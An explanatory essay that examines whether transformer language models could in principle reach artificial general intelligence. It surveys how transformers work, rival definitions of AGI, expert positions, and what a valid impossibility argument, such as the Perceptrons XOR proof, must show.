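# Can transformer language models reach artificial general intelligence in principle? What an argument that they cannot would have to show

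## What a transformer language model is, and what is being denied

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and produces text by choosing one piece after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, but there are rival definitions, and part of the dispute depends on which one is used. Many people think transformer language models can never become AGI. Others, including some who run the companies that build the models, expect AGI within a few years.

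The statement "transformers cannot be AGI" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how transformers work.

### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt "The day after Monday is" into tokens, the units that the model handles. Rare words often become several tokens, but this example treats each of the five words as one. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. All later steps are arithmetic on the five resulting vectors.

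The lists pass through a fixed number of layers, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe formally. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between positions. For every position the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, by multiplying the position's current list by three matrices of learned numbers. The score that governs how much position i draws on position j is

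s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one: the share for j is exp(s(i, j)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all the positions that i may draw on. Position i then receives the values v(j), each multiplied by its share.

As an invented example, suppose that at the last position, "is", the score for "Monday" is 3, the score for "after" is 2, and the other three scores are 0. Then 66% of what arrives at "is" comes from "Monday", 24% from "after", and about 3% from each of the rest. Real models run many attention heads side by side. In a model that generates text this way, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's list separately, and the next layer starts.

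After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Tuesday" might get 0.95. The program picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on six tokens instead of five. A full stop might come next, and then a special end marker, which halts the program. If F stands for one run of the network plus the choice of a token, then token 6 = F(tokens 1 to 5), token 7 = F(tokens 1 to 6), and so on.

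The model's context is the text it can take in at one time, including its own output so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a limit of one million tokens of input and 64,000 of output.

The loop matters for harder questions, such as which day comes 100 days after Monday. A model that has to answer with its next token gets only a fixed number of sequential computing steps, because its number of layers is fixed. If it first writes "100 = 14 × 7 + 2", those tokens join the context, where later runs of the network can use them, and the model only has to count two days on from Monday to reach "Wednesday". Most modern language models use this technique, called chain of thought, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it strictly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve.

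### Where the numbers come from

The learned numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, also called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and they start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of existing text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted that token, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "Tuesday" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9; at 0.95, the loss is 0.05. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves them all a small step that way. This is repeated many times on more text. The model comes to predict "Tuesday" because its weights were adjusted to lower the loss, without anyone entering a rule about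 weekdays.

Models then go through post-training. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro's post-training used instructions paired with good responses, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a person or machine scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, explains in an interview with James Manyika of Google that a machine can score computer programs and mathematical proofs by running or checking them (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Gemini's pretraining data also included images, audio and video. So a current model may still produce one token at a time even though its training went well beyond predicting text.

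Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. After that, anything the model learns from a conversation is held in the context and disappears with it, unless something outside the model stores it.

That "something outside" is often an agent, which is a model plus an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. The model writes a request to run some code, search the web or open a file. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent could answer the 100-day question this way by running one line of code. The program can also save notes and load them later, so an agent can retain a fact for months without any change to the model's weights.

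People in this debate often misunderstand each other because some mean the model alone and others mean an agent built around it. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no search. He doesn't count systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best as pure. That is a reasonable way to use the words, but neither the pure model's limits nor the agent's successes necessarily carry over to the other. An impossibility claim therefore has to specify which of the two it covers.

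### Five claims under one slogan

The slogan can mean any of the following:

- (a) Today's recipe, made larger, will not produce AGI. The recipe is a transformer with pretraining and the present kinds of post-training; "larger" means more weights, more data and more computation.
- (b) No transformer trained only to predict text will.
- (c) No transformer will, however anyone trains it.
- (d) No system that learns from data will, whatever its architecture.
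- (e) No computer will, whatever program it runs.

If no computer can reach artificial general intelligence, then no learning system on a computer can, and neither can any transformer. Claim (e) therefore entails (d), which entails (c), which entails both (a) and (b). None of these entailments holds in reverse, and (a) and (b) are independent of each other. Today's training recipe already includes reinforcement learning, images and sound, so even a flawless proof of (b) would not apply to Gemini 3 Pro.

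Claim (a) could also be true while (c) is false. Suppose that general intelligence requires practice at acting and observing the results, and that today's recipe supplies too little of it at any size. Enlarging the recipe would then never produce general intelligence, because the obstacle would be the training. A network with the same layers might still succeed if it were trained on the missing kind of experience.

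Something like this split already exists in working software. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small system that uses no text. One transformer, with about 5 million weights, turns each video frame into a short vector. Another, with about 10 million, predicts the next frame's vector from the vectors of recent frames and an action. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and a second term in the loss keeps the network from mapping every frame to the same point, which would make prediction trivial. To act, the program searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. On a task that involves pushing a block to a target, it had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM, the most similar earlier method.

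A 15-million-weight model that pushes simulated blocks shows that "transformer" and "text predictor" mean different things, though it is no evidence that transformers can reach AGI. One of its authors is LeCun, probably the best-known critic of language models, who evidently does not object to the transformer as a component.

### Who holds which

LeCun clearly holds (a). Shortly before leaving Meta, he said that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 overview from the news site Transformer. He also clearly rejects (d) and (e). In the conversation with Manyika, he has "no question" that machines will one day equal people in all domains, and the alternative he is building at his company AMI Labs learns from data, as language models do.

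His statements on (b) vary. The strongest is a remark to Wired, repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In June 2026 he was milder, saying that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports. Taken literally, this concedes that language models could get there. In Seoul in October, he granted that next-word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that model the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald story. That is a forecast about where progress will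 come from, which is weaker than a claim of impossibility.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, goes somewhat further. He told the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, in *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"*, that AGI is possible but that deep learning in its present form will not get there alone. He wants hybrids in which neural networks recognize patterns and older, symbolic methods handle planning and reasoning. His view comes close to (c) if the transformer has to do everything unaided, but it does not exclude a transformer as one part of a larger system.

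His evidence is mostly about particular trained systems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University experiment on a block-stacking version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best of the robot-control models derived from language models. On a four-block version it had not seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, and the robot-control models failed. This is a real weakness in those models and a fair reason to want a planner. But (c) is about every setting of the weights that any training could reach, and the experiment tested only two trained models.

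The two strongest claims are (d) and (e). The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, with colleagues, defend a version of (d). They argue that learning human-like cognition from data would take an infeasible amount of computation, whatever the learning method. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend (e) in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that the human mind is a kind of complex system that mathematics cannot model well enough for any computer to run the model.

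These positions also differ in the kind of "cannot" they involve. Something is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and physics do not rule it out, whatever resources it takes. It is possible in practice if people could assemble the data, chips and money. Whether it will happen soon is a third question. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim about what is possible in principle. Van Rooij and Guest make a claim about resources, though the difference would hardly matter if the computation needed more steps than the universe has room for. LeCun's "slow way" concerns practice. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was talking about "soon" when he put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Even if he is wrong about the date, AGI could still be possible in principle.

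### What the survey of experts asked

People who defend the slogan often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), published with a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

That is a broad version of (a), since "current AI approaches" includes more than language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* restated the question as one about scaling up large language models. This change is mostly harmless, because anyone who doubts that scaling up all current approaches will work should also doubt that scaling up language models will. The phrase "dead end" is more misleading, because it suggests that current approaches lead nowhere,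 when the respondents judged only that scaling them up will probably not be enough. The respondents gave no verdict on (b), (c), (d) or (e). The panel's chapter on robots and other embodied systems finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that reach human-level performance, which is hard to reconcile with (e).

The 76% figure also has smaller problems. The 475 participants chose which topics to answer, and only 31% chose the questions on embodied AI, so the figure may describe well under 475 people. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, so no respondent had seen a system from 2026. It is also unclear what "current approaches" should now include. If a laboratory improves its models by changing how it does reinforcement learning, one respondent might call that scaling up and another might call it the new idea they thought was needed.

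### Whether the strongest systems are still transformers

For (c), it matters what is inside the systems that people point to. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that transformers are the critical component of essentially all large language models in use, and named GPT, Claude and Gemini as families of text-generating models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro describes a transformer-based "mixture of experts", in which each token activates only some of the network's weights. Google DeepMind's page *Gemma 4 31B*, which covers a family of models with downloadable weights, describes the 12-billion-weight version as a single transformer that takes in text, images and sound together.

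Not every recent model runs the loop described above. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* describes a Google model, built on Gemma 4, that generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. The model still relies on attention, but an argument that depends on generating one token at a time would need changes to apply to it.

"Transformer-based" is also an imprecise description. The Gemini 3 Pro model card attributes part of the model's improvement to developments in its architecture but does not describe them. If a system with an unpublished design does something that critics had thought no transformer could do, and the network inside is an ordinary transformer, then that example no longer supports (c). But if the company has added a new kind of memory or a separate search program, a defender of (c) can fairly reply that the addition may explain the success. Failures are just as ambiguous, since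 the added part may have caused them. Transformers are so common that the most likely explanation of any particular success is still that a transformer was mainly responsible. A model with public weights, run without tools, would give much clearer evidence, because anyone could check what it is.

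## What "AGI" means, and arguments that settle the matter by definition

Researchers disagree about what AGI is, so even complete knowledge of a system's internals would not settle whether it is AGI. Most definitions concern what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. Critics of language models sometimes add a condition on how the system works inside, which can rule out transformers before anyone has tested one.

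### What the main definitions measure

The broadest definition is also the most mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike, so they tied it to no particular senses, goals or hardware. In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the score of an agent π is

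Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and one with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure for finding K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also ranks agents without setting a score at which AGI begins.

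Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This measure accounts for the knowledge a system starts with, the experience it then gets, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A language model's training on a large part of the internet counts as experience, so the model gets less credit for what it can do afterwards.

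Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade systems by performance and generality, with autonomy as a separate scale. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, where "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Generality means breadth, including the ability to learn new skills, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. Morris and colleagues deliberately judge systems by what they do, not how they do it. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they chose this approach because researchers still know little about the mechanisms inside many AI systems, and they leave room for definitions based on mechanism later. The scheme's practical weakness is that it sets out requirements for future benchmarks but includes no set of tests that anyone could run, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)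 points out.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply test items. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to derive ten components, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Physical skills and professional know-how don't count. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, which covers questions such as the name of someone you met yesterday.

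OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticize this definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* because the list of tasks to test never stops growing.

Landgrebe and Smith set the most demanding standard. Their book, as Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, claims that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, and that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace people in natural environments. Rapaport replies that people don't make exact predictions either; human drivers, for example, have accidents. Human ability covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it, so AI researchers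 don't need to achieve perfect emulation. More recently, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe intelligence more modestly, as responding adequately and without preparation to processes whose past is a poor guide to their future. People can do that, so it is a fairer test, and whether a machine could pass it is an open question.

### Whether people are general

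LeCun thinks the word "general" is a mistake. "Humans are extremely specialised," he said in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, and we miss this because we can only imagine problems that we can understand. The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which LeCun co-authored, uses the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as its example. Carlsen is superb by human standards but weak next to a chess program that is not especially hard to write, so people in general, Carlsen included, are bad at chess.

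Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right about that, but it doesn't help show that transformers cannot be AGI. If "general" means good at every possible problem, people fail too, and the word no longer distinguishes people from machines. If it means as broad as a person, LeCun's point doesn't change the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues want something harder in some respects, a system that can learn to surpass people at everything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't.

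### The argument from definition

Some people try to get an impossibility result out of the definition itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. AGI requires some property P.
2. A transformer, by its nature, lacks P.
3. Therefore no transformer can be AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A version of the argument appears in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discuss an essay that declared AGI already achieved. Will Conner, who disclaims any expertise, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Conner writes that if this is right, language models cannot attain general intelligence even in principle.

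Conner's conditions are abilities that one could test, for example by putting a system in an unfamiliar situation and watching whether it sets itself a sensible new goal. The second premise is then a claim about what transformers can do, so it needs evidence or a proof beyond the definition. Failures by today's models would not be enough, because "by its nature" covers every possible setting of the weights.

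P can also name a mechanism, such as biological learning, weights that change during use, or consciousness. The second premise may then be true by inspection, and the conclusion follows at once. But someone who wants to know whether a transformer could do every job in an insurance company learns nothing from it, because a system could do all those jobs and still not be AGI in this sense. Goldfeder and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey of definitions for a related reason: it gives engineers no test that a system could fail.

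Much of the argument's appeal comes, I suspect, from words that can be read either way.

"Understanding" is the clearest case. The argument that AGI requires understanding and transformers lack it works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of the word. If understanding means being able to explain a subject and handle new questions about it, AGI plainly requires it, but whether transformers lack it has to be tested. If it means an inner grasp that makes no difference to performance, transformers may well lack it, but it isn't obvious that AGI requires it.

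Someone who includes P in the definition of AGI might say that certain abilities are impossible without this mechanism. Perhaps, for example, nothing can hold a job for ten years unless its weights change. That would be worth knowing, but the important claim is that the job requires changing weights, and a definition cannot establish that.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar distinction. One can define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from some range, or posit a hidden property called intelligence that explains the performance. They argue that evaluation needs only the average. That average still depends on the range of tasks and on the time and computation allowed, which is why *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats any claim about AGI that doesn't specify the range as ill-posed.

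In the same Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin defends the view that performance is not enough for intelligence. He argues that a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is convincing as a point about the word "intelligent", but it does not show that the table would be bad at anything. Nobody could build the table, either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of only 100 tokens, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant to a conceptual point, which is fair, but any system small enough to exist must produce most of its answers by some method other than looking them up.

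### Why someone might keep the definition anyway

Those who argue from a definition can fairly reply that a definition can pick out something that matters, and that people who drop it whenever a machine does something impressive will end up applying "AGI" to whatever machines can already do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this has happened. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people now use it for high benchmark scores or economically useful work.

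They also care about mechanism because two systems can agree on every case tested so far and disagree on the next one. In one experiment they describe, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. Maudlin makes a similar point about fruit. A glance in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that something grew on a plant, but not if you know that people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

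This is a sound reason to distrust benchmarks. But mechanism serves here as evidence about what a system will do in new cases, so whoever proposes the definition must still show that some ability is missing. The researchers detected the models' overconfidence by looking at their answers.

The term's history also supports arguments from definition less than their proponents suggest. For the original meaning, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formal definition, which counts only performance. Marcus himself has proposed a performance test with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would take success on eight of its ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The standard for AGI has also shifted in both directions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that the field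 used to redraw the boundary after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, so that machines still fell short. The leading laboratories now have an incentive to draw it so that machines qualify.

### An imagined office worker

A hypothetical system performs as well as a competent employee in every job a person can do remotely from a computer. It learns each employer's procedures by reading and by keeping notes in files, without any change to its weights.

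| Definition | Is the system AGI? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No yes-or-no answer | It would do well in many environments, but the scale has no pass mark |
| Chollet | Not enough information | How much prior knowledge and practice it needs for each new skill |
| Morris and colleagues | Very probably, at "competent" level or above | Breadth and quality of performance |
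| Hendrycks and colleagues | Perhaps just short | Whether notes count as memory, and abilities that offices rarely use, such as keeping a beat |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether remote jobs are most of the valuable work, and whether it outperforms people or only equals them |
| Landgrebe and Smith | They would deny that it could exist | Whether the jobs require adequate responses to truly new situations |

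Frozen weights alone do not settle any row. They come closest to doing so under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to test underlying abilities and not tricks that compensate for missing ones. If the notes don't count, the system could lose 10 points and score at most 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks such a score would be too generous, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. He regards long contexts and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. That seems right for a conversation that is lost when the window closes. It is harder to say what is fake about the office worker's notes if the system still knows the client's name in March and acts on it.

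### Whether AGI already exists

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in Nature that current language models have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and removed requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in one Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say the models had reached the first two tiers.

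The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his co-authors shift their argument. They define AGI by what humans can do, but they reject as anthropocentric the objection that some human tasks involve controlling a body. Story is right about the wording, but it is easy to fix by stating, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that the definition excludes motor skills.

A comparison with Hendrycks and colleagues is more damaging, because only four months earlier they had used a similar human standard and given GPT-5 57%. Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Chen and his co-authors looked mainly at mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, where the models were strong. Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory, vision and hearing the same weight as mathematics. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the Nature essay, treats human-level intelligence as many intertwined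 abilities, so that models have it in one sense and lack it in another. The two sets of results fit that description well.

The dispute returned in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, who had said earlier in the year that he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, now said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition or a test. Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman had conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Huang had made the same claim months earlier by a much lower standard, which an AI agent would meet by building a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

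Astra did well on the kind of test that proponents of these definitions had asked for. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet's definition also requires counting everything Astra learned in training, which the number of actions leaves out.

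In the same month, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI says that an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalized and checked it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had earlier discounted AI proofs as recombinations of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. This problem is not obscure, but a mathematical proof is little evidence of flexibility in other fields, and one model's achievement cannot automatically be credited to another.

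Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" means, so no test result would settle it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. In his terms, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies adopted the term, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn better than we do from far less reading. Both could accept all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, transformers are already AGI, so the claim that they cannot reach it is false. Under Bach's, the claim is still open, and anyone who makes it has to show that no transformer could learn that efficiently.

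## What an impossibility argument must contain, and who bears the burden of proof

To show that no transformer could do something, one first has to write the claim out in full:

No system in class S, trained by any method in T with resources up to R, achieves goal G.

Suppose someone proves that a transformer with frozen weights and no tools, trained only to predict the next token of text, could not do every remote office job as well as a competent employee, even with all the text and electricity that people could supply by 2040. The proof would not cover a transformer with tools, because that system can run programs and keep notes. If training also included reinforcement learning, a proof about what text contains would not be enough, because the model could learn from the results of its own attempts.

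Removing the limit on R makes some claims false, because a big enough network could in principle act as Maudlin's look-up table for every prompt up to some fixed length. Changing G to something no employer asks for can make the claim true but useless. For example, no transformer can decide for every program whether it will ever halt, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can.

Enlarging S, T or R makes the claim stronger and harder to prove, while a more demanding G makes it weaker and easier to prove. The usual mistake is to prove an easier version of the claim and present it as proof of a harder one. The five readings of the slogan in the first section differ in how they set these terms. For example, "today's recipe, made larger" fixes T and leaves R open, whereas "no computer will" includes every possible machine in S.

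### Five requirements

An argument that transformers cannot reach AGI therefore has to do five things:

1. State its class: which systems, which kinds of training, and how much of it.
2. Define the goal by what a system can do, without reference to the mechanism inside.
3. Use premises that hold for every member of the class, and not only for today's models.
4. Leave room for people, and for what machines have already done.
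5. Survive every addition that the class permits, such as chain of thought, tools, memory and further training.

Including a mechanism in the definition of AGI settles the question by stipulation, as the previous section showed. In practice, most of the trouble comes from premises that are true of only some transformer language models. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tested GPT-2 on the prompt "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) recounts that GPT-3, which came out the same year, could do such sums. GPT-2 did fail, but its failure didn't show that every pure language model would.

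Published proofs can go wrong in the same place. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An article in Frontiers of Computer Science claimed to show that SAT requires exponential time, which would have settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

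Rapaport finds a similar gap in Landgrebe and Smith's book by separating two senses of "cannot". Complex systems such as the brain cannot be modeled mathematically in the epistemic sense if nobody currently knows a method, and in the logical sense if there could never be one. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical "cannot" but support it with the epistemic one, writing for example that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". They also need to show that no unknown type would work, and for this they rely mostly on the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. Turing's proof doesn't have this gap because it covers programs that nobody has written yet, much as Carnot's theorem covers heat engines that nobody has built.

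An impossibility argument can rest on a valid theorem and still fail because it would also rule out something that already exists. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys, among other results, the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible learning problem with equal weight. These theorems don't show that no transformer can be a general learner, because they apply just as much to whatever learning procedure the brain uses. People can still learn because the problems they meet are a small and orderly part of all the possible ones. An argument that text predictors can never find an important new proof has had a similar problem since September's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, at least if the argument covers the model behind that result.

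Under this requirement, an argument can still rule out transformers without ruling out people if it names something that people have and transformers lack, and shows that artificial general intelligence requires it.

Finally, an impossibility argument must specify which additions to the transformer it covers. In the 100-day question from the first section, a proof that a transformer can't count off arbitrarily many days in a single run might be correct but not apply to the same transformer when it uses chain of thought. A skeptic can exclude chain of thought from the class of systems being considered, but then the conclusion doesn't cover the products people use.

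### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known impossibility result about neural networks comes from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron in its simplest form has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

Now ask it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each of the four possible cases puts a condition on the weights:

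| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any, however much data or computation it uses. XOR is the smallest case of the book's more general problem of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can solve this problem only if at least one of its feature detectors depends on every input.

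A second layer removes the obstacle for XOR. Let one unit output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and let another output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds 0.5, which is correct in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could represent more, but they doubted that anyone could train them. A single-layer perceptron has a learning rule that provably finds correct weights whenever such weights exist, and nobody had a comparable theorem for deeper networks. They openly called their doubt "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited researchers to confirm or reject it. But it appeared in the same book as the XOR proof, and it is easy to remember the two as one result. Guerzhoy notes that if the claim is read broadly, to mean that even multilayer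 networks can't handle complex functions at available scales, it becomes a claim about what is tractable rather than about what an architecture can represent. The XOR proof doesn't support that broader claim.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with intermediate layers could learn useful features for tasks such as XOR. They used backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how much each weight contributes to the error. The method wasn't guaranteed to find the right weights, but it often found good ones. The earlier inference about deeper networks was invalid because the lack of a proof that training will succeed doesn't imply that it will fail.

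### Which kind of obstacle

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, sorts arguments against language models by the alleged obstacle to human-level language generation. That goal is narrower than AGI, but the categories also apply to AGI.

- **Not computable.** No program on any computer could do it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems is of this kind.
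- **Intractable.** A program could do it, but only with an infeasible number of steps. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued along these lines that human-level thought requires a solution to the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out what a change does and does not affect.
- **Not learnable.** The right weights may exist, but training won't find them from a feasible amount of data.
- **Not representable.** No setting of the weights would do it. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots" this way, as a comparison between language models and n-gram models, which choose the next word by looking at a fixed number of preceding ones. An n-gram model can't add two integers of arbitrary length.
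- **Category error.** Language or understanding isn't a computation at all, so the question of how well a computer does it never comes up. Bender and Koller's claim that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" is an example.

The obstacles concern different letters in the full claim. A claim of uncomputability makes S include every computer, while a claim about representation limits S to a particular architecture. Intractability depends on R, and learnability depends on both T and R. The charge of a category error is an objection to defining G by performance. Guerzhoy also separates definite claims about computability and tractability from hedged ones, such as Fodor's. A claim that a task *is* intractable needs a proof, while a claim that it *may be* is a conjecture.

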